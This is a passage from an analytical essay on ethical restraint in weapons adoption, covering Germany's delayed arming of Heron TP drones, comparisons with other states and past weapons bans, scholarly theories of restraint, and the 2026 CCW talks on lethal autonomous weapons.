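The decision ended what Jennings (2022) called "more than a decade of deliberations", but some of that delay came from the Euro Hawk affair and the lawsuit rather than from ethical objections. The part easiest to attribute to the objections lasted three years and ten months, from June 2018 to April 2022. It began when Germany leased aircraft that could carry missiles but left the missiles out because the coalition had not agreed on them. If the SPD had dropped its objections when it entered government in December 2013, approval might have come up to eight years earlier, though the ministry would still have needed some of that time to choose a drone. The refusal of December 2020 accounts for at most sixteen months of the delay.

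These figures measure only the delay in approval, and Germany took much longer to get a usable weapon. AFP reported in 2022 that the missiles should arrive within two years, but Defense Magazine's *Killing with a joystick is bad* (2024) reports that the drones were still unarmed in July 2024. Parliament first had to approve rules for their use, which the ministry had not finished writing. Those rules were one of the conditions for the SPD's and Greens' consent, so the objections were partly responsible for this further delay.

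The war in Gaza, though unrelated to the German debate, also slowed the programme. When it began in October 2023, Germany temporarily returned its leased drones in Israel to the Israeli air force, and crews did not resume flight training there until April 2025. *Bundeswehr buys more huge strike drones from Israel* (2025) reports that the missiles had apparently still not arrived that June. Meanwhile, a Heron TP was helping NATO guard undersea cables in the Baltic. Wall, in *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP*, reports that the German air force also blamed the military situation in Israel for the delay.

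The government treats the missile as so secret that in October 2025 it refused to tell parliament, even in a classified answer, which type it had chosen (*Rüstungsimporte aus Israel*, Bundesregierung, 2025). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any have been delivered. On 4 November 2026 the budget committee approved a supplementary purchase of weapons for the Heron TP. CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) still described armed flights as a future step.

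By then the original reason for arming the drones no longer applied. Germany withdrew its troops from Afghanistan in 2021 and from Mali in 2023, so armed German drones never protected the camps and convoys described in the ministry's report. The ministry now justifies the weapons as a way to deter an attack on NATO.

### Countries that went ahead

American officials had doubts about armed drones before September 2001. That July, the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's killings of suspected militants as extrajudicial. The same summer, CIA director George Tenet questioned whether someone in his job should be operating an armed drone. The attacks of 11 September ended this hesitation within weeks.

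Israel had armed drones by about 2004, according to foreign reports, but its military censor stopped the Israeli press from saying so until 2022. This made it hard for Israelis to object to the drones themselves. They did object to targeted killing, the practice of killing particular people, often from the air. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army had to judge each such killing on its facts, and could not kill a suspect it could reasonably arrest. The ruling did not limit which aircraft Israel could use.

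Britain fired its first missiles from a Reaper in Afghanistan in 2008, nearly fourteen years before the German decision. British campaigners raised many of the same objections. In 2015 a British drone strike in Syria killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen who had joined Islamic State. A parliamentary committee pressed the government to explain its legal grounds, but Britain kept its armed drones and later ordered a newer model.

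Turkey could not get armed drones from the United States, so it developed its own, the Bayraktar TB2, and was using it against Kurdish fighters by 2016. It then sold the drone abroad, and in autumn 2020, while the SPD was arguing about the Heron TP, Azerbaijan used TB2s to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery. China was also selling armed drones, and Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria had carried out drone strikes by early 2016. German restraint did not slow this spread, because Germany was never an important supplier.

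Britain is the most useful comparison, since it and Germany both fought the Taliban as members of NATO. Armed drones were probably more useful to the British, because the fighting in Helmand, where they were based, was much heavier than in the German sector. German troops could also call on allied aircraft, so they still had air support when Germany refused to arm its own drones. France's military situation was closer to Germany's, because soldiers from both countries were in Mali, although the French had a more dangerous mission. France had also flown its drones unarmed, but it announced in 2017 that it would arm them and carried out its first strike with them in 2019.

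The main political difference was that Germany's SPD, which had many members who objected to armed drones, could block them. Merkel needed the party's votes for most of this period, and it could refuse the drones without bringing down the government. No party in a similar position opposed them in Britain or France. Germany's history also made any use of force abroad more controversial there. But the veto worked partly because Germany risked little by going without armed drones, since no enemy was threatening the country itself in 2013 or 2020 and its allies already had them.

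### American rules on strikes

Criticism affected how the United States used drones. President Barack Obama greatly expanded the strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and critics accused him of killing people in secret, far from any declared battlefield and on uncertain evidence. In May 2013 he issued rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. They allowed a strike only if the target posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans and the strike was nearly certain not to kill or injure civilians.

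In July 2016, President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly totals of strikes and deaths. The first release reported 473 strikes since 2009 and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths. Independent researchers had counted several times as many civilian deaths, but until then the government had published no overall figures they could dispute.

It is hard to say how many lives Obama's 2013 rules saved. Strikes in Pakistan had been falling since 2010, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. There is better evidence from Somalia. In 2017 President Trump exempted parts of the country from the rules, and he later replaced them with looser ones. American strikes there rose from about fifteen in 2016 to more than sixty in 2019. Obama's rules had probably held the number down, though the United States was also stepping up its campaign against the militant group al-Shabaab.

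The disclosure order did not last either. Trump cancelled the yearly totals in March 2019, which ended official figures on CIA strikes. A separate law, which he could not cancel by himself, still required the Pentagon to report the civilians it killed. Biden tightened the rules on strikes again in 2021 and 2022, and Trump reportedly loosened them soon after returning to office in 2025. Criticism of targeted killing therefore narrowed the American use of drones, but mostly under presidents willing to listen to it.

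### Attack drones for Lithuania

Germany has since bought a different kind of drone, the loitering munition, much faster. It flies to an area, waits above it and then destroys itself by crashing into a target. In April 2025 the German army announced its first two contracts for such weapons so that troops could start testing them, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved €268 million for each of two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the order at 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2 and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus. The first should go in 2027 to the brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania to deter Russia. Both models had passed tests with live warheads by mid-November 2026, according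 to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026).

These weapons are closer to autonomy than the Heron TP. Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) explains that their software analyses what the sensors detect and proposes targets, and a person approves the attack before the drone locks on. This is not autonomous targeting, though some drones in Ukraine have gone further. Germany has nevertheless moved some way towards the automated killing that critics warned of in 2020.

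Yet the Bundestag argued mostly about ownership, cost and reliability. Members worried that the American investor Peter Thiel, whom a Green politician accused of openly rejecting democracy, owned part of Stark. The company promised in writing that he had no access to its operations. The committee capped spending at €1 billion per manufacturer unless parliament approved more. Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defence budget for the SPD, told Defense News that "we have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world."

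IMI, an antimilitarist research group that had long opposed armed drones, complained that there was hardly any political debate left, only a public argument about whether the drones worked. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst admits in *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026) that years of demonstrations, including displays of quilts commemorating children killed by American drones, had no lasting effect on policy.

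Russia's invasion is the obvious reason for the change. It explains the decision on the HX-2 better than the one on the Heron TP, because the brigade in Lithuania would be the first to face a Russian attack. The expected targets have also changed. Much of the German objection to armed drones came from the American killing of suspects in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. That objection applies less to a drone meant for Russian armour, so some Germans who opposed arming the Heron TP could support the HX-2 without changing their principles.

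## What separates restraint that held from restraint that failed?

Germany went without armed drones for years because a party that objected to them held a veto and allied aircraft could protect German troops in the meantime. Objectors to gas or submarines faced quite different circumstances. Several scholars have compared such cases to find out what makes restraint last. The most detailed comparisons are by two American lawyers, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both published in 2015, and by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who built on their work in 2022.

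### Three accounts

Watts looks for the answer mainly in the weapons themselves. He uses six criteria to separate weapons that tolerate regulation from weapons that resist it:

- Effectiveness: states rarely give up a weapon that wins wars or reaches enemies whom other weapons cannot. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries can reach soldiers inside bunkers, and Watts thinks this is largely why armies may still use them on soldiers, despite the suffering they cause.
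- Novelty: the record is mixed. States agreed early to limit gas and bombing from balloons, but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons. Officers accept a new weapon more readily if it resembles an old one.
- Deployment: a weapon that armies already rely on is hard to ban, though states sometimes accept limits on its use.
- Medical compatibility: states are readier to ban a weapon if army doctors cannot treat the wounds, as with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.
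- Disruptiveness: powerful states often try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, as Britain did with submarines, and nearly always fail.
- Notoriety: public disgust makes a weapon easier to restrict, and campaigners can stir it up.

Watts admits that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any of these. He also points out that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even if they refuse to ban it.

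Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, asks a narrower question, which is what makes a ban succeed. By success she means that states adopt the ban and that it limits how much they use the weapon. She lists eight factors that seem to help:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- Nobody can aim it at a military target or control its effects.
- It is ineffective.
- Other means can achieve the same military purpose.
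- The ban is clear and narrow.
- An earlier rule already covers this weapon or a similar one.
- The public and campaign groups care about it.
- Enough states commit themselves, including those that make or use the weapon.

Crootof gives little weight to the claim that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, because campaigners have made it about nearly every weapon they wanted to ban. Scharre and Lamberth miss this when they summarise her as finding that weapons that cause such suffering are more likely to be banned. Near-universal agreement that a weapon is indiscriminate does not guarantee a ban either. Most people would call nuclear weapons indiscriminate, but no country that has them has accepted a ban. Crootof does not rank her factors, but she observes that most failed bans were on extremely effective weapons that nothing else could replace.

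Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between whether states want restraint and whether they can achieve it. Whether they want it depends on the weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", which may come from the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians, or the threat to political order or to peace. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas but also far more valuable militarily, so the major powers destroyed their declared stocks of gas and kept their nuclear weapons.

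Whether states can manage restraint depends on four further conditions. They need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not. They must be able to comply, which submarine captains could hardly do if they had to surface and warn their targets. They must be able to check whether others are complying. Restraint is also easier when fewer states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet without any treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing Germans caught with one.

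### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts treat military value as very important, but they differ on how to write a rule, and Watts offers no criterion for doing so. Crootof favours narrow bans and thinks the United States might have joined the mine treaty if other governments had accepted the exceptions it wanted. *Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, from the American research organisation CNA, similarly argues that the United States stayed out of the cluster munitions convention because the ban was too broad. Scharre and Lamberth think complete bans last longer because nobody has to argue about exceptions during a war. The two positions are compatible if a ban defines the weapon narrowly and then forbids it completely. The blinding-laser protocol, for example, covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently and forbids all use of them as weapons.

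Scharre and Lamberth also differ from Watts on disruptive weapons. They argue that rulers have a reason to restrain a weapon that threatens the political order, while Watts takes the same threat as a sign that restraint will fail. Both can be right, because the qualities of a weapon that alarm the strongest state also attract its rivals. The Japanese shogunate could maintain its limits on gun-making partly because it had no such rivals.

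The lists differ most on reciprocity, which Scharre and Lamberth consider essential and the two lawyers, Watts and Crootof, leave out. Lamberth and Scharre's later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites James Morrow's study of how armies obeyed the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep their word. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." Watts and Crootof, unlike Scharre and Lamberth, both treat public opinion as a separate factor. The German drone debate and Carter's decision on the neutron bomb are hard to explain without public opinion.

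### Fifteen cases compared

The table applies six conditions, drawn from these accounts, to fifteen cases. Each coding describes the situation when a government had to decide whether to hold back. A weapon had low value if it would have achieved little in the war at hand or if something else could do the job. This judgment leaves aside any harm to the user's reputation. A line was clear if both sides could tell what it forbade. Breaches were visible if other governments would soon have noticed them. "Few states" means no more than three governments had to hold back. A question mark means the coding could reasonably go the other way.

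In the first seven cases, restraint lasted two years at most or never began. In the other eight it lasted at least three years.

| Case | Low value or a substitute | Clear line | Enemy could reply in kind | Breaches visible | Few states needed | Not yet in general service | Outcome | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow, 1139 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unaffected | None |
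| Bombs from aircraft, 1911 | No? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unaffected | None |
| Gas, 1914–15 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Delayed | Less than 1 |
| Submarines against merchant ships, 1915–17 | No | No? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Delayed | 1 to 2 |
| Submarines against merchant ships, 1939–41 | No | Yes? | No | Yes | No | No | Delayed (Germany only) | About 0.1 |
| City bombing, 1939–40 | No | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | Delayed | Up to 1 |
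| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unaffected | 0.3 at most |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Narrowed | Limits still hold |
| Gas, 1939–45 | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Narrowed | 6 (the whole war) |
| Nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Narrowed | Still unused |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes? | Prevented | Still holds |
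| Neutron bomb, 1977–81 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delayed, then narrowed | 3 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Yes | Prevented | Still holds |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No? | No | No | Narrowed | 13 in Finland |
| German armed drones, 2013–22 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delayed | About 4, perhaps 8 |
| *"Yes" in the first seven cases* | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | | |
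| *"Yes" in the last eight cases* | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | | |

The table omits exploding bullets and cluster munitions because they would largely repeat the rows for expanding bullets and mines. It omits Japanese guns because there is no good evidence that ethical objections affected them, and the American heat ray because its technical faults make it too hard to tell why it failed.

Several of the doubtful codings are for military value. Expanding bullets are coded as low in value because the ban covered only wars between its parties, and jacketed bullets worked well enough in those wars. Gas would have added little to the bombing of German cities but could have done great harm on the Normandy beaches. Mines had little value for most of the governments that signed the ban in 1997, because those governments did not expect an invasion, but they had more value for Finland when it joined.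 American planners found few good targets for nuclear weapons in Korea, though Eisenhower still thought the weapons worth considering.

Other codings depend on what the condition means. Armies used gas heavily in 1918 but no longer used it routinely by 1939, so it was arguably no longer in general service. The United States had produced and stored germ weapons but never used them in battle, so "prevented" refers to the remaining stages of adoption. North Korea could not reply with nuclear weapons, but its Soviet ally could. Scharre and Lamberth would probably code the 1936 submarine rule as unclear, because it allowed some attacks and forbade others. It is coded "yes" here because the governments that broke it understood what it said.

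Low military value separates the two groups best. It was present in six of the eight cases where restraint held and in none of the seven where it failed. This result is less solid than it looks, because anyone who knows that an army gave up a weapon will be tempted to conclude that the weapon was not worth much. If every doubtful coding of military value went against this pattern, the counts would be three of eight and two of seven, which is hardly a difference.

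Every case where restraint lasted had a clear line, but so did four of the seven failures. A clear line therefore looks necessary but not sufficient. Restraint lasted in all six cases that combined a clear line with low value.

Visible breaches were, if anything, more common where restraint failed. Armies can seldom hide what they do in battle, so everyone soon knows about a gas attack or a sunken liner, but this helps only if somebody is able and willing to respond. Secrecy matters more for weapons production. The number of states that had to cooperate also made little difference. Scharre and Lamberth base their point about the number of states largely on the Cold War treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, which are not in the table because their main purpose was to stabilize the arms race.

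The cases where restraint held met an average of 4.4 conditions, and the others met an average of 3. But the hydrogen bomb met five and its development still went ahead almost at once, so it deserves a detailed look.

Truman's advisers disagreed about the hydrogen bomb's military value, and he sided with those who thought the country could not do without it. The other five conditions favoured restraint. A ban on testing would have been a clear line, and other countries could probably have detected a test. The Soviet Union was also capable of building the bomb. Only two governments had to agree, and neither yet had the weapon. Still, the objection delayed the programme by four months at most.

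One reason is that nobody proposed an agreement to the Soviet Union. Favourable conditions make an agreement easier to reach, but somebody still has to propose it. The other reason is that before either side has a weapon, each may hurry to build it for fear of coming second. Truman was at this stage, and he went ahead with the bomb because the Russians could build it too. Once both sides have a weapon, each may hold back for fear of what the other will do, so reciprocity does much more to restrain the use of weapons than their development.

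### Do states give up only useless weapons?

Many sceptics think the other conditions don't matter, because states give up only weapons they don't want. M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes, wrote in 1928 that the Hague conferences had restricted weapons "in inverse proportion, more or less," to their effectiveness. The delegates condemned expanding bullets and free balloons, and kept high explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Richard Price, the historian of the chemical taboo, similarly calls the 1899 gas ban "almost a throwaway", since no delegate's country had the weapon.

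Later treaties fit the pattern fairly well. Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, is right that views of a weapon's usefulness have done much to shape the final texts. But she goes too far in arguing that the outright prohibitions in the CCW mostly cover weapons that states had no military interest in, such as blinding lasers. The US Army was about to produce such a laser, and a Chinese company was advertising one. CNA found that the United States, Russia and China made the same choice on all six agreements it examined, signing five and refusing the convention on cluster munitions. Because their politics differ so much, a shared view of what is useful in war is a more likely explanation than a shared view of what is wrong.

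The sceptics' most detailed case concerns gas. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, argues that the best modern armies avoid chemical weapons because they don't work for them. These armies survive by hiding and win by moving fast, and gas contaminates ground they want to cross. Gas is also cheap to defend against, at about $500 to $600 per soldier for a mask and suit, whereas no armour a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve gas sarin in crowded Tokyo trains, an ideal place for an attacker, and killed about a dozen people. An army fighting in the open would need tons of it, and most nerve gases do not keep for long.

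On this account, gas is worth using only against civilians or between armies that are stuck in place. Iraq's war with Iran, Syria's attacks on its own towns, and the return of chemicals to the trenches in Ukraine after the essay appeared are all consistent with that.

The argument explains very well why rich armies agreed to destroy their gas in the 1990s, but it explains restraint in the Second World War less well. ACOUP argues that it is unlikely any of the powers would have held back if they had thought gas could win the war. But a weapon can be worth using if it merely helps, as much military equipment does. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes them slower and less accurate.

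The best way to test the sceptics' claim is to ask whether soldiers wanted the weapon. If we judge a weapon useless because nobody used it, the argument is circular. There are several cases where soldiers did want a weapon and went without it:

- General Marshall asked for gas against Japan in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate, though the war soon ended.
- German drone crews wanted missiles for their aircraft.
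- American commanders in Iraq repeatedly asked for the heat ray.
- Finland had about a million mines and destroyed them, and it now plans to make more.

Price and Tannenwald also point to the first ten years of the nuclear age, when the United States had little to fear from Soviet retaliation. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and the Chinese islands of Quemoy and Matsu. Its leaders thought their conventional forces were weak, but they did not use nuclear weapons in any of these crises.

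States have therefore held back weapons that their own soldiers considered useful. But sceptics can still make the weaker claim that states give up only weapons they can do without, which is much harder to refute. The United States was winning in 1945, Germany could call on allied aircraft, and Finland did not expect an invasion when it destroyed its mines. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, but the war never threatened its territory, and the scientists who studied the question expected little benefit from them. No government in the fifteen cases knowingly risked its country's survival to avoid using a weapon it thought immoral.

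Crootof offers gas and anti-personnel mines as two exceptions to the rule that states keep effective weapons. The gas example has held up better than the mine example. For mines, she cited a 2014 American promise to stop producing or acquiring them, made with the aim of eventually joining the treaty that bans them. The United States never joined and no longer has a general ban on using mines.

Price and Tannenwald reply differently to the sceptics, arguing that a weapon's stigma partly shapes how useful people think it is. They point out that officers never agreed that gas was useless, and that military establishments often assessed it favourably. But armies that found gas distasteful had neglected it between the wars, so by 1939 a planner could reject it on practical grounds without considering morality. Something similar happened with the heat ray in Afghanistan. A ban can also later change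 people's reasons for rejecting a weapon. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them.

This reply weakens the sceptics' case, but it risks being circular, since one could blame any unfavourable judgement of a weapon on hidden stigma. It is most convincing where documents show that stigma affected decisions before the practical judgement was made, as with the tiny interwar budget of the US Chemical Warfare Service. It is least convincing for germ weapons, which the United States had spent more than two decades developing before Nixon's staff judged them of little use.

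### Why inspections are hard to agree

States may also fail to agree on restraint that would benefit them all, because they cannot check on each other safely. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection thorough enough to prove a state is keeping its promise may also reveal how to defeat that state.

In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon while another tries to catch it. Suppose the first state has a 10 per cent chance of finishing the weapon in a given period, which would reveal it to everyone, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing an unfinished effort. The chance of exposure is then 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.9), or 55 per cent. Leaving aside any discount for future gains, the first state will comply only if 55 per cent of the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance is at least as large as the expected gain from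 cheating, minus the cost of building the weapon.

Inspectors must have enough access that the risk of getting caught deters cheating. But with too much access, they may learn so much about the other side's weaknesses that their government would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If no level of access avoids both problems, the two states cannot agree, even though both would be better off without the arms race.

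Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different periods. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see, so nobody needed inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would show how poorly armed it was. One official feared "disclosing the nakedness of the land" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

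In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq even though he had given up his banned weapons by 1996. The office that had hidden those weapons also guarded his life, so inspections could expose how he was protected while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. When the American and Soviet governments agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they protected their other secrets by limiting inspectors' access and using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

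Coe and Vaynman's theory applies much more to limits on owning weapons than to limits on using them, since an attack on a city is visible without inspections. It fits the American rejection of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, but not Nixon's willingness to accept that treaty without them. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state wants a weapon unless an agreement makes it worth giving up, so their theory explains little about a government that has already decided to do without it.

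Limits on weapons are even harder to check when the technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Vaynman's later book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement between enemies, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

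### The objections nobody recorded

Eight of the fifteen cases produced restraint that lasted at least three years, but the success rate for all objections to new weapons is probably lower, because historians mostly know about objections that reached a conference, a treaty or a cabinet meeting. If an officer or engineer complained about a new shell and his superiors ignored him, there may be no record of it.

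Even objections by governments can be missing from lists of arms control attempts. In 1899 Russia proposed to forbid all new firearms and more powerful explosives. Both proposals failed completely, and neither appears among the more than forty attempts that Scharre and Lamberth tabulate. Adding such cases would lower the success rate. It might also weaken the link between clear rules and lasting restraint, since a ban on all new firearms is a very clear rule.

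Some successes are missing too, such as any designs that a ministry quietly dropped after a legal review. But Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception when states compete, and most new weapons have reached armies without a treaty limiting them. The unrecorded failures therefore probably far outnumber the unrecorded successes.

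## What have the campaign and talks on autonomous weapons achieved?

The objection to autonomous weapons is among the best recorded ethical objections to any weapon. A coalition of human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments have discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since May 2014. After twelve years, governments have a shared description of the weapons and a list of precautions, but no binding rule. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

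### Three objections and the replies

Critics doubt that software can reliably apply the rule of distinction. A soldier has to tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a tool, and notice when a fighter is surrendering or too badly wounded to keep fighting. He must also hold his fire if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, which takes judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that people who launch these weapons probably won't know whom or what they will hit, or when and where.

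The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could obey the law better than people do. A machine does not fear for its life, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, and it does not avenge dead friends. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians. The US government has made a similar case in Geneva. Its delegation said in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that governments should ask how to get humanitarian benefits from the technology as well as how to limit its risks.

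Arkin's argument is about machines that somebody might build, and he has supported a moratorium until researchers can show that such machines outperform people. The frightened infantryman is also the wrong comparison for many of these weapons, because a drone pilot far from the front is in no danger either and can look through the same camera. Still, the objection will weaken as the software improves. It is already weak for a weapon that hunts warships in the open sea, where there are few civilians to confuse with the target.

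The next objection is that no one is responsible for a machine's errors. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be waged justly only if someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make mistakes, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is meaningless. He concluded that using the weapon is wrong if it would be unfair to blame any of them.

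Defenders reply that a commander who releases a weapon he cannot predict is reckless, and that his state is liable for what it does. This covers the worst cases, but not a commander who took every reasonable precaution and whose weapon killed a family anyway, because criminal law generally requires a guilty mind. The same gap exists today when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so autonomy would widen it more than create a new one.

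The third objection is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and so should not have the power to decide who dies. A Red Cross expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said these weapons reduce a human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations."

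One reply to the dignity argument is that a shell fired over a hill also kills people whom no one has considered individually, and it is hard to see how a death is less dignified because software aimed the weapon. Supporters can answer that a person at least decided to fire the shell at that place. That distinguishes artillery from a drone that searches a district for hours, but not very well from a drone sent against one trench for two minutes. Unlike the other two objections, the dignity objection would still apply if the software were perfect, but it is also the hardest to prove to someone who doesn't already feel it.

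### From experts' meetings to a draft

France chaired the first meeting, which lasted four days. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that the CCW's consensus rule clearly mattered to the governments that chose to hold the talks there. After two more informal meetings, the Fifth Review Conference in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met almost every year since.

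The group's first substantial product was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. The members agreed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether new weapons are legal. The principles contained no prohibitions, and one of them, which American diplomats like to cite, is that the technology might help armies comply with the law.

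By 2021 most members wanted a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). That December the experts could not recommend negotiations. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, blamed a small group including Britain, the United States, India and Russia for using the consensus rule to stop them. In 2023 the members settled on the vaguer task of formulating "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

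The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus," so any delegation could reopen a point the others thought was settled. Support for moving to negotiations still grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the draft was good enough to begin, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the end of the experts' first session in 2026 the number had passed 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

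Campaigners also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 countries supported the first resolution in 2023, a vote that ICRC (2024) welcomed as a sign of momentum. The 2025 resolution got 156 votes, and the one on 29 October 2026 got 163. Support barely changed even as the demands grew. In 2023 governments asked the secretary-general to collect their views. In 2025 the UN General Assembly text urged the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 governments called on it to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one.

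### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and went wrong on the first day, when Russia objected to the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They had several proposals for the experts' next mandate, which 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compares with the final decision:

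| | Kind of text | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

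A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the plan's supporters then gave it up phrase by phrase in closed meetings on the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

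Under the adopted mandate, the experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, with the first session starting on 1 March 2027. They are to write, by consensus, an instrument that specifies how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. They will also consider whether the laws need further development. In their 2028 report, they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

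The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. That is partly right, because the experts previously had to list elements of an instrument and now have to write the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC's view is more convincing, because the members postponed the question that divides them and will need the consent of the same governments to answer it in 2028.

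The conference did formally endorse the elements that the experts had adopted on 4 September. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. According to the elements, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too much.

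The talks' main achievement is that Russia and the United States accepted such a list. But the Red Cross complained that the elements mostly confirm general rules armies already had to follow. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose effects nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support, but the experts' text does not include it.

### Where governments stand

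The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document is easier to update and needs no ratification, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Before the current administration took office, the State Department had already told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding text, and American officials worried that a treaty would deprive law-abiding countries of uses that save lives. Russia also says existing law is enough, and wants humanitarian concerns balanced against the needs of defence. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

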